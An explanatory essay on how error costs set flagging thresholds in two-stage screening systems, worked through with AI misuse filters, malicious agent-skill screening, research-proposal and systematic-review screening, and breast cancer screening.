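# Should AI misuse filters flag too much and let reviewers sort it out? Error costs and thresholds in two-stage screening

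## How error costs set the threshold in one stage and in two

Two-stage screening is a way to find rare items in a stream too large for experts to read. In the first stage, a cheap automatic check goes over everything and flags possible matches. In the second, a slower and more expensive reviewer, such as a doctor, a moderator or a stronger computer model, checks only the flagged items. Hospitals use it to look for tumours, and banks use it to look for fraud. The companies behind AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT use it to look for misuse, meaning requests that would help someone do harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network.

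People who build two-stage screening systems often hear that the first stage should flag too much, because a reviewer can throw out a false flag but nobody looks again at a case the first stage let pass. The argument behind this advice comes from decision theory, and it shows how far to move the first-stage threshold as well as in which direction. The answer depends on estimates of what each error costs, how good the reviewer is and what a review costs. The advice is sound for some values of these quantities but makes matters worse for others.

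Suppose a filter checks a million requests to an AI system, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 96 of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 49,995 | 50,091 |
| Let pass | 4 | 949,905 | 949,909 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 49,995 harmless requests in the top row are false flags, or false positives. The four harmful requests in the row below are misses, or false negatives. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 0.01%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, here 96%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 96 out of 50,091, or 0.2%. The last two are easy to mix up, but this filter flags only one harmless request in twenty and 99.8%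 of its flags are still wrong.

Most filters give each item a score and flag those above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false flags. The operator separately chooses whether to block or escalate flagged items. Blocking means withholding the answer or stopping the task, which affects the user immediately. Escalating means sending the item to the second stage without yet acting against anyone.

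### One stage: Elkan's threshold

Take first a filter that blocks whatever it flags, with no reviewer behind it. Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request, and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. Blocking costs (1 − p)B on average, because it does damage only when the request was harmless. Letting the request pass costs pL on average. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, and that rearranges to

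p > B / (B + L)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule, starting from a cost matrix, a table with one cost for each pairing of verdict and truth. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives a compact derivation. If blocking a harmless request costs B = 10 and letting misuse through costs L = 1000, the threshold is 10/1010, or about 0.0099. The filter should therefore block a request even when it has a 99% chance of being harmless. Elkan's everyday example makes this seem less perverse, since a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

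The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. B = 1 and L = 100 give the same threshold as B = 10 and L = 1,000, so whoever sets it doesn't need a dollar figure for a miss, only the number of wrongful blocks they would accept to prevent one. The ratio can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, while approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. A misuse filter has the same reason to use a lower threshold for questions about nerve agents than for questions about shoplifting.

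The p in the rule is the true probability that a request in live traffic is harmful. A classifier's score often differs from it, because developers tend to train on collections with far more harmful examples than live traffic contains. Elkan derived a correction for this, assuming that only the base rate has changed. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a new request a 99% chance of being harmful, the odds are 99 to 1. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, those odds shrink to 99 to 9,999, a probability of 0.0098, which is just under the threshold worked out above. So a score of 99% from this classifier does not quite justify a block, even when a miss costs a hundred times as much as a wrongful block. Ling and Sheng add that the formula needs accurate probabilities. If a classifier ranks items well but gives inaccurate probabilities,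 the operator has to find the best threshold by trial on labelled examples.

Measured precision also falls when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests software that tries to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector does respectably on the usual summary measure, ranking an attacked run above a clean one about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and if they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true. It also flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of the harmless runs that most resemble attacks, so the false-positive rate depends on which harmless runs the tester picks. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will face, so *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety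 service, reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

### What makes an error recoverable

The operator partly controls B, because it depends on what happens after the filter flags a message. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, considered three costs for blocking a legitimate message, relative to the cost of letting one spam message through. If the filter deletes what it blocks, the cost is 999. If it returns the message with a request to resend it to a private address, the cost is 9. If the recipient does not care about the extra work this makes for the sender, the cost is 1. *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* also uses a cost of 1 for a filter that only marks a message as possible spam. Under Elkan's rule, the three costs give thresholds of 0.999, 0.9 and 0.5.

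On 2,893 messages, the plain version of the filter, set for deletion, caught 74% of the spam with 99.4% precision and lost about two legitimate messages. With each lost message counted as 999 missed spam messages, those two losses made the total error cost more than four times what it was without a filter. With the filter set to return messages instead, and the weight lowered to 9, nearly the same filter cut the error cost to about a quarter of what it was without one. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that such a filter needs "safety nets" to be viable. The weight drops from 9 to 1 because the recipient stops counting the sender's work, which is the same in both cases.

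An error is recoverable if a later step will find it and can reverse it before it does harm. This does not depend on which error people call "positive". If a spam filter deletes what it flags, a false flag is unrecoverable, but a miss is recoverable because the recipient sees the spam and deletes it. The opposite is true of a misuse filter that escalates, because a reviewer reads the false flags but nobody reads the misses unless another check catches them. However, a false flag in the misuse filter is unrecoverable if the system blocks immediately and nobody reads the queue, and only partly recoverable if the reviewer restores the answer a day after the user needed it. An appeals process helps only the users who appeal.

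### Two stages: when to escalate

Now put a reviewer behind the filter. Let c be the cost of a review, including any delay to the user. Let r be the share of harmful items that the second stage catches, and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Leaving an item alone still costs pL. Escalating it costs c for certain, plus p(1 − r)L for the chance that the item is harmful and the reviewer clears it, plus (1 − p)fB for the chance that it is harmless and the reviewer blocks it. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

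p > (c + fB) / (rL + fB)

Medicine has had this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate both with the cost and harm of the test included, and the formula above is their lower threshold in different notation.

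With L = 1000 and B = 10 as before, suppose a good reviewer has c = 1, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The threshold is then 1.5/900.5, or about 0.0017, so the operator should escalate anything with more than a one in 600 chance of being harmful. A filter working alone should act only above one in 101. The reviewer therefore makes the first-stage threshold about six times lower, which is the whole case for flagging too much. The popular form of the advice more or less assumes that reviews are free and reviewers never block anyone wrongly. In that case c and f are both zero, the threshold is zero, and the operator should send everything to review.

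With a poor reviewer (r = 0.5, f = 0.2), the threshold is 3/502, or about one in 167 (0.006), which is still below the one-stage threshold but not by much. On these error costs, no item is worth escalating once a review costs more than about 8.4 with the good reviewer or about 3 with the poor one.

When the loss from a miss, L, is much larger than the other costs, doubling it roughly halves the flagging threshold in both the one-stage and two-stage systems. The ratio of the two-stage system's first-stage threshold to the one-stage threshold stays near (c + fB)/(rB), which does not contain L. L therefore affects how strict the whole system should be, but how much lower, proportionally, the first-stage threshold can be when a reviewer follows depends almost entirely on the reviewer.

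Review also has an upper limit, which is missing from the popular advice. With the good reviewer, blocking outright has a lower expected cost than review once p exceeds about 7.8%, because the reviewer wrongly clears one harmful item in ten and each of those errors costs 1000. With the poor reviewer, the limit is about 1.4%. Review therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.17% and 7.8% with the good reviewer, but only between 0.6% and 1.4% with the poor one. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is most valuable at the one-stage threshold, where an operator without a reviewer would be indifferent between blocking an item and letting it pass. An operator may still want a person to check clear-cut cases before acting on them, but for reasons other than expected cost as calculated here.

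All of this assumes that r and f stay the same whatever the item's first-stage score. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this assumption leads to too little testing under the medical formula. Clinicians can adjust the cut-off of a test with a graded result to require stronger evidence for an unlikely case than for a likely one, which makes the test worth more than the fixed formula allows. Other factors can make review worth less than the formula implies. The items just above a lowered threshold may be the hardest to judge, reviewers may miss something that turns up once in 600 items, and attackers adapt. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives a rule for chains of models that drops the assumption. The first model passes an item on when the second model's chance of being right about it exceeds the first's by more than the cost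 of using the second model. The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing those chances for each item.

### Two stages on a million requests

In the example of a million requests, the first stage sends about 50,000 to the second, and 96 of these are harmful. If the second stage has a recall of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 81 of the 96 and wrongly blocks 500 harmless requests. Recall across the two stages is 0.96 × 0.84, or 0.81. The table compares this result with the alternatives, using the same costs as before (L = 1000, B = 10, c = 1).

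| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| First stage alone, blocking | 4 | 49,995 | 0 | about 504,000 |
| Both stages | 19 | 500 | 50,091 | about 74,000 |

If the first stage blocks everything it flags, the total cost is five times that of having no filter, even though it misses only four harmful requests. On average, a flagged request has a 0.19% chance of being harmful, and blocking lowers the expected cost only when that chance is above 0.99%. Adding the second stage brings the total cost to a quarter below that of having no filter. Reviewers' time makes up two thirds of the remaining cost, so the advantage would disappear if each review cost 1.5 instead of 1.

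These totals are costs relative to a perfect filter facing the same traffic, so they work for comparing filters on that traffic but would be misleading for comparing two services whose users differ. Elkan found this mistake in a well-known loan dataset, whose cost table assigns the bank a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer but no benefit for lending to one.

Recall multiplies across stages only if the stages err independently, meaning a harmful request that gets past one is no more likely than other harmful requests to get past the other. Böttcher and Felder assume independence but say that test results may be correlated in practice. The assumption matters little for recall here. The first stage misses 4 of the 100 harmful requests and the second would miss 16, so the final catch must be between 80 and 84 however the misses overlap.

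The number of harmless requests wrongly blocked depends heavily on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. A second stage with a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would wrongly block 9,999 harmless requests if it read everything. If its mistakes are independent of the first stage's, 5% of those requests, or about 500, are in the queue. If both stages misjudge the same harmless requests, nearly all 9,999 could be. The queue holds the 5% of harmless requests that looked most like harmful ones, so an operator should measure f on flagged items rather than on ordinary traffic.

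A second stage in series can never raise recall, so it becomes less worthwhile as misses become more harmful. Böttcher and Felder calculate the best plan for a patient with a 2% chance of bowel cancer. When the benefit of treating a sick patient is less than 2.33 times the harm of treating a healthy one, it is best to treat only after three positive tests in a row, which finds 61% of cancers. When the benefit is between 2.33 and 20 times the harm, it is best to require two positive tests, which finds 68%. Above 20 times, it is best to treat after one positive result on a cheap stool test, which finds 73%.

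### When reviewers can read only so many

The formula assumes the operator can always buy another review at the same price, c, but many operators have a set number of reviewers. Suppose the reviewers can read only 10,000 of the 50,091 items in the queue, and take them in order of arrival. They will see about 19 of the 96 harmful requests in the queue and catch about 16 of those. Now suppose a stricter threshold for flagging lowers the first stage's recall to 80% and its false-positive rate to 1%. The first stage would then flag about 10,000 items, and the reviewers would read nearly all of them and catch about 67 harmful requests, roughly four times as many.

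Reading the highest scores first avoids the worst of this, and has the same effect as raising the threshold until the queue fits the available review slots. In the formula, a shortage of slots works like a higher c, because reviewing one item takes a slot from another. If the shortage makes a slot worth 5 instead of 1, the range in which the good reviewer is worth using shrinks from 0.17–7.8% to 0.6–4.1%.

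Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, treat the review limit as a constraint from the start. They use two thresholds, sending items between them to human review and deciding the rest automatically, and look for the pair that gives the best result within the review budget. When both errors cost the same, the items to review are those closest to a probability of 0.5. This matches Böttcher and Felder's result, since 0.5 is the one-stage threshold for equal costs. In their simulations, Muric and Minton find that extra review has diminishing returns. They assume accurate probabilities and reviewers who never err, so these returns are the best case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a stricter version that counts reviewers' mistakes in the loss. Under its rule, if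 no threshold meets both the error and workload limits, the system may not run unless a person checks everything, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

A review queue can overflow even when the average workload is within capacity. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated review workloads on several fraud datasets. In one, the average workload was 46% of incoming events, below the capacity of 50%, but 41% of periods exceeded capacity. Reviewers also change how they work as the queue grows. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written drafts and finds that, as more work arrives, the best policy is to skip review for more of the drafts and spend less time on the rest. So r depends on the threshold, and an operator who measures r in a quiet month and then lowers the threshold may not get the same r.

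### Capping one error when nobody can price it

The thresholds so far depend on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. If nobody can judge that, an operator can use an older method, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The operator sets a ceiling on one error rate and then chooses, among the rules that meet it, the one with the lowest rate of the other error. For example, an operator could decide to flag at most 1% of harmless requests and catch as much misuse as it can within that limit. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* points out that the method does not need the base rate either. As *Imbalanced classification* (2020) explains, a threshold that exactly meets the ceiling on a test sample may well have a higher error rate on the whole population, so procedures that guarantee a ceiling have to leave a margin.

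Setting a ceiling on false alarms for a misuse filter implies a cost for false alarms relative to misses, even if nobody states it. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) gives an example in which a 5% ceiling on false alarms leaves a 36% chance of a miss. If the two errors cost the same, the total cost is 0.41, while the rule that minimises cost accepts about 16% of each error, for a total of 0.32. The 5% ceiling would minimise cost if a false alarm cost about 3.6 times as much as a miss, so whoever picks 5% is acting as if that were true.

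The uncapped error can also turn out very high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) shows this with American data on which defendants reoffended. A comparison rule that kept one error rate under 25% left the other far above that. A rule that could leave uncertain cases undecided, for "further assessment", kept both rates under 25% among the cases it decided. Leaving cases undecided is another way to escalate them, but the limits on the two error rates determine how many there are, and the guarantee does not cover what the next stage does with them.

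### What the last points of recall cost: SkillScreen

Few studies measure the whole trade-off, but Huang, Quan and colleagues did in *SkillScreen* (October 2026), where they wanted very high recall and reported what they gave up to get it. They built a screen for agent skills, which are files of instructions that an AI agent loads to do a task. People share skills through public registries, and some steal passwords or run hostile code. SkillScreen is a small language model that scores the text of each file, and files above the threshold go to a human reviewer. The main test used 1,500 malicious and 447 harmless skills, with no family of attacks appearing in both training and test.

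Raising SkillScreen's recall from 95.6% to 99% increased the average share of harmless skills it flagged from 3.2% to 22.6%, a sevenfold rise. Depending on the training run, the share was 2.0–4.0% at the lower recall and 19.9–24.6% at the higher.

Whether the extra recall justifies the added false flags depends on the base rate. If 1% of skills are malicious, 10,000 skills include 100 bad ones. The extra recall catches three or four more of them and adds about 1,900 harmless skills to the queue, or roughly 565 for each extra catch. With the good reviewer and the costs used above, each extra catch costs about 850 and saves 900, which is close to break-even. If one skill in 10,000 is malicious, each extra catch takes about 57,000 false flags and costs some 95 times what it saves. The decision to lower the threshold depends on the skills this adds to the queue, not on the queue as a whole. At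 a base rate of 1%, Huang and colleagues put the whole queue's precision at 4.5% at the 99% setting, far above the escalation threshold of 0.17%, but only about 0.18% of the added skills are malicious.

The figure for 99% is also imprecise, because only the 15 lowest-scoring malicious skills determine the threshold. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate there runs from 13.5% to 37.0%. Some of the remaining misses may be impossible for any screen of this type to catch. All five training runs missed the same 42 malicious skills, and several of those have nothing suspicious in their text because the harm is in the accompanying code.

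On skills from sources absent from training, the false-positive rate at 99% recall was 50.5%. Thresholds that flagged 8–11% of harmless skills during tuning flagged 56–64% of harmless skills from these new sources. A registry that hired reviewers based on the tuning rate would have had about six times as many false flags as it planned for.

Huang and colleagues also tried a second stage, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed SkillScreen's flags and only those it confirmed were kept. Recall on the main test fell from 98.9% to 71.8%. Independent errors would have given 71.3%, but the match is weak evidence of independence because the first stage caught so much that the result had to fall between 71.0% and 72.1%. The false-positive rate was 0.6%, compared with the 0.15% that independence predicts. That would fit the worry that both stages wrongly flag some of the same innocent items, but 0.6% of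 447 skills is only about three skills. The loss of recall is much better established, and it matters for the advice to flag too much. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, raising the first stage's recall from 95.6% to 99% would add at most about three points to the system's final recall, and GPT-5.5 would still have to review all the extra flags.

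## Research proposals and systematic reviews: where the case for recall is strongest

Research funders and scientists who write systematic reviews have the best case for a first stage that puts recall ahead of everything else. Both start with a large set of documents that people used to check one by one, and both want software only to reduce the number people must check.

### An Indian funding programme

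Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested two ways of narrowing down proposals for a national funding programme in India. A screening committee had picked 323 of the 959 proposals for peer review. One method looked for keywords from hand-made lists that reflected the programme's priorities, which favoured policy research over technology. The other asked a large language model whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes.

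| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices flagged | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices missed | 68 | 175 |
| False flags | 115 | 96 |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |
| Precision | 68.92% | 60.66% |

Nagarajappa and colleagues judge the methods mainly by recall, and conclude that the keyword method suits early screening better even though it raises more false flags. Peer reviewers will spend some time turning down proposals that the software wrongly keeps, but no expert reads the ones it wrongly drops, so those applicants get no real assessment of their work.

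The conclusion looks right, but these results would support it without any argument about recall. The keyword method missed 107 fewer of the committee's choices and raised only 19 more false flags, so it is the better choice unless a false flag is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a miss. It also had higher precision, so a funder who cared only about wasted reading would probably have picked it too. Testing the argument for recall would require two methods, or two settings of one method, where better recall came with clearly worse precision.

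The result is also weak evidence about language models in general. The model tested gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so there was no threshold to lower. To make the filter conservative, the researchers added rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases.

The methods were scored against the committee's choices, so flagging a good proposal that the committee had overlooked counted as a false positive. The committee's choices also only determined which proposals went to peer review, so nobody knows how many of the 68 that the keyword method missed would have been funded.

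Even so, losing a fifth of the committee's choices is a lot for a method recommended for its recall. If the programme used the keyword screen before committee review, the committee would read 370 proposals instead of 959 and lose 68 that it would have wanted, or one for about every nine readings saved. If losing a good proposal is worse than doing nine more committee readings, the programme should keep reading everything. Nagarajappa and colleagues describe such a loss as an "irrecoverable institutional failure", and anyone who agrees with them should hesitate to use this screen.

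Combining the methods might have helped. They disagreed on 314 proposals, including 94 that the language model kept and the keyword method dropped. Passing on every proposal that either method kept would have sent the committee 464, still less than half the total. The study does not report how many of the 94 the committee chose, so it is unclear how many of the 68 misses this would have recovered.

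### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to gather every study on a question. A search returns thousands of records, and reviewers screen the titles and abstracts before reading the full text of whatever is left. In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) put recall first because full-text reading easily removes a false flag, while an eligible study dropped at the abstract stage usually stays lost. The Indian study gives much the same reason. Their review, in *CARF*, was about verbal autopsy, a way of working out why someone died by interviewing relatives, used where many deaths are not certified by a doctor.

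The CARF team had a large model screen about 3,800 abstracts and write out its reasoning. Its decision differed from the experts' in 1,346 cases, and for each one an expert noted what the reasoning had got wrong. The team then trained a smaller model on the reasoning and the notes, and tested it on 1,000 other records, 166 of which were eligible.

| | Eligible studies missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|
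| CARF | 6 | 119 |
| Same small model, trained on reasoning without the notes | 6 | 325 |
| Same small model, trained on decisions only | 15 | 106 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no extra training | 10 | 149 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no extra training | 13 | 117 |
| Grok 4.3, no extra training | 13 | 123 |
| PubMedBERT, an older kind of text classifier | 45 | 56 |

The first two models both have a recall of 0.964, but one sends 206 more ineligible studies to be read in full. A team that looked only at recall could not choose between them.

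Elsewhere in the table, extra recall adds few false flags. CARF found nine more studies than the model trained on decisions only, with 13 more false flags, or about 1.4 per study. SkillScreen's last few points of recall added roughly 565 false flags per extra catch at an assumed base rate of 1%. Here one record in six is eligible, which explains much of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues also reviewed their models' false flags and rated about one in five as a borderline case that a careful reviewer might well have sent on.

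Recovering the six studies CARF still missed would produce far more false flags per study. In four of the six cases, CARF's written reasoning first supported including the study and then reversed. Similar reversals came before 268 correct exclusions, so flagging every record with a reversal would produce 67 false flags per study recovered. Reviewing every rejected record would find all six studies, with about 119 false flags per study. These comparisons are all rough because Agarwal and colleagues trained each model once and the 95% intervals for recall often overlap (0.923–0.987 for CARF and 0.870–0.958 for Claude Sonnet 5).

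Skipping the first stage can improve recall. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compares three ways of screening papers on dangerous pathogens with the open model gpt-oss-120b, treating epidemiologists' final decisions as correct. Recall was 0.81 when the model screened abstracts and then full texts, and 0.89 when it skipped the abstracts and screened every full text. Recall was 0.92 when the epidemiologists screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts, but the comparison favors this method because the epidemiologists could not have rejected at the abstract stage any study they went on to include.

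Skipping the abstracts raised the running time from 4.2 to 9.6 hours and the cost of converting papers into readable text from about $37 to $303, and it produced more false flags. But a few more hours of computing and $267 are worth spending to gain eight points of recall on a review that may inform public health policy. In the two-stage formula, a very low second-stage cost puts the first-stage threshold close to zero.

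Flagging more also raises recall less dependably than one might expect. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared nine screenings of the same 1,131 records for a review of what people's gaze means to others: one by the review's lead author, one divided among four student assistants, and seven by versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. No workflow found more than 83.9% of the 316 eligible records. One Gemini 3 run kept 63% of all records and found 77% of the eligible ones, while the lead author kept only 42% and found 83%.

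Adding a second reader helped far more. The lead author missed 54 of the 316 eligible records and the assistants missed 56, but both missed only six of the same ones. Together they kept 57% of all records for full-text reading and found 310 of the eligible ones. The Gemini 3.1 run with the highest single recall used a loose threshold and kept almost the same share, but it found 265, which is 45 fewer than the human readers found with ordinary thresholds.

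Repeating a model run helped much less. Two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions gave different answers on 94 records, 29 of them eligible, and together found 276 eligible records. Both runs missed 40 eligible records, compared with about nine if their mistakes had been independent. A second check is most useful when it comes from a person or model that makes different mistakes.

### Who gains from a flag, and who was going to read it

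Flagging generously is safer in these two fields partly because a flag is good news for the person it concerns. An applicant whose proposal the software flags gets a proper reading. If the flag was wrong, the applicant is turned down later, as they would have been without it. The author of a wrongly flagged study never hears about it. The harm to the person flagged, B in the threshold formula, is therefore close to zero, and a wrong flag mainly wastes the reader's time. A misuse filter's flag, by contrast, marks someone as a suspect, and a wrong one can mean that they are refused an answer or lose their account.

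A flag can be a burden in research funding too. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, where an algorithm looks for proposals too immature for peer review and suggests that a human overseer remove them. According to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a news report on one funding round, the foundation's algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success. Two human reviewers checked the flags and restored 46 of them.

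Acting on the flags alone would have rejected 46 proposals that people thought worth reviewing, 38% of those flagged. The foundation had people check the proposals it was about to reject, so they see the good proposals that the algorithm wrongly flags, and peer reviewers see the weak ones it misses. This is better than the arrangement described in the Indian study, where nobody looks at what the software drops. But applicants still have little recourse if the human check fails, because the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 call for healthcare research allows no appeal against dismissal at the eligibility stage.

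Flagging generously is also safer here because people were going to read everything anyway. The Indian committee went through all 959 proposals, so a false flag only means it still reads a proposal the software could have spared it. Nobody was going to read a million chatbot requests by hand, so every flag a misuse filter escalates to reviewers adds work.

This is only partly true of systematic reviews. Reviewers would have read every abstract anyway, but a false flag sends them to a full paper they would otherwise have skipped. The lead author in the gaze review took about a minute per abstract, and the epidemiology study puts a full text at about four minutes. At those speeds, screening CARF's 1,000 test abstracts by hand would take about 17 hours. CARF's 119 false flags would add about 8 hours of full-text reading, leaving a saving of about 9 hours. The 325 false flags from the model with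 equal recall would add nearly 22 hours, more than the software would save.

Reviewers also lose patience, and the "la Caixa" Foundation began screening partly because its reviewers complained about being sent poor proposals. "If they have a big workload they won't do it," Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation says in the news report. A funder that ignores the work that false flags create may end up with fewer good reviewers to correct them.

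### Auditing the rejected pile

Nagarajappa and colleagues treat a miss as final, but it is final only because nobody checks the rejected proposals. Someone could read a random sample of them.

The keyword method rejected 589 proposals, including 68 that the committee wanted. A person who read 60 of the rejected proposals at random would expect to find about seven of those 68. Scaling seven in 60 up to all 589 gives an estimate of 69 misses. The method found 255, so its estimated recall is 255 / (255 + 69), or 79%, which is very close to the true figure. The estimate is imprecise, because seven finds in 60 are consistent with a recall anywhere from about 66% to 90%. But an afternoon or two of reading would have shown that the method was losing good proposals, and would have recovered seven of them.

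In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that no calculation on the flagged items can put a useful limit on how many eligible items the screen missed. Someone who read every flagged item and nothing else would see the same thing whether the rejected pile contained no eligible items or only eligible items.

The recall figures in the gaze review may all be too high, including the 98% for the two human workflows together, because Figalová and colleagues checked eligibility only for records that at least one of four chosen workflows had kept. Nobody read the other 209 records in full. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of them, and on a second look, two of those 13 should have gone to full-text reading.

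Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out how large a sample has to be. If a fraction ε of the rejected pile is eligible, the chance of finding no eligible items in a random sample of n is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that chance under 5%, n has to be at least 59 when ε is 5%, and at least 299 when ε is 1%. So a team that reads 299 randomly chosen rejects and finds none eligible can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the pile is eligible.

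When a screen rejects many items, even a small share of wrong rejections can mean many misses. In their worked example, a screen flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and rejects the other 70,000. An auditor reads 300 of the rejected sentences and finds none relevant, which still allows for up to 853 misses. The auditor also reads 500 of the flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant, which implies at least 4,983 relevant sentences among the 30,000. Recall is then at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%, with 95% confidence. Finding one relevant sentence among the 300 rejects would have lowered that bound to 79%.

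The method assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes and that nobody changes the screen after seeing the results. A team that uses the misses it finds to improve the screen, as it probably should, needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

Several reviews published in 2026 did audits of this kind. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded records and restored seven, giving an estimated screening recall of 98.6%. *The Illusion of Replacement* had a single author and no second human screener. Its audit of 120 of 840 exclusions implied that screening had lost about 77 eligible records, 6.2% of those in the pool. The review also traced citations, which gave some of the lost papers another chance of being included.

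For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), the team audited 150 of a language model's 2,343 rejections, sampling a larger share of the less certain ones. Nine of the 60 less certain rejections needed another look, and the re-screening that followed added 12 papers to the review. The team accepted the high-confidence rejections without re-screening them.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) found one wrong exclusion in a sample of 207, and notes that the 1,860 unaudited exclusions could contain anywhere from zero to about 50 more. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) checked 50 of 131,525 excluded records and found none eligible. If those 50 are treated as a simple random sample, the result is compatible with about 7,600 eligible records among those excluded.

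Audits get much harder when the target is rare. In the example of a million requests to an AI system, the filter caught 96 harmful requests and passed four, along with 949,909 other requests. To show with 95% confidence that the filter missed no more than ten, which would put its recall above 90%, an auditor would have to read about 226,000 of the passed requests and find nothing harmful. Because the filter did pass four harmful requests, an audit of that size would find at least one about two times in three, and so fail to show that recall is above 90%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that choosing each item based on earlier ones cannot avoid this problem, because the number of readings any valid audit needs grows with the size of the set of passed items divided by the number of misses the audit has to rule out.

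## Breast cancer screening: how expert readers handle rare cases

Few women screened for breast cancer have it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. A missed cancer often comes to light by itself, unlike a good proposal that a filter drops. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a clear screening and the next one an interval cancer. Researchers can count these cancers to estimate misses, which most screening systems have no way to do. The estimate is rough because some interval cancers were not visible on the earlier images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found signs of cancer in only 37.

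### From image to biopsy

Screening starts with a mammogram, an X-ray of each breast from two angles. In most European programmes, two radiologists read it. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the process at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, where two radiologists discuss any case that either reader flags and decide whether to call the woman back. If they do, she has more imaging, and if that still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a biopsy, a tissue sample that a laboratory examines.

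Each step removes false flags but also misses a few cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old Karolinska mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, readers had flagged 241 of the 379 women with cancer and 17 of the 379 healthy women. The discussion cleared 11 of those 17 healthy women, but also nine women with cancer.

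### MASAI: a second reader for one image in ten

Having two radiologists read every image takes a lot of expert work when almost all images are normal. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the design of the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested whether an AI score could be used to choose which images need two readers. A commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

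The cut-off made sense because, in earlier studies, images scoring 10 had included 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, the rate is more than 50 per 1,000 in the top tenth and fewer than one per 1,000 in the rest. A second reading costs about the same whatever the score, but a woman in the top tenth is at least 60 times as likely to have a detectable cancer.

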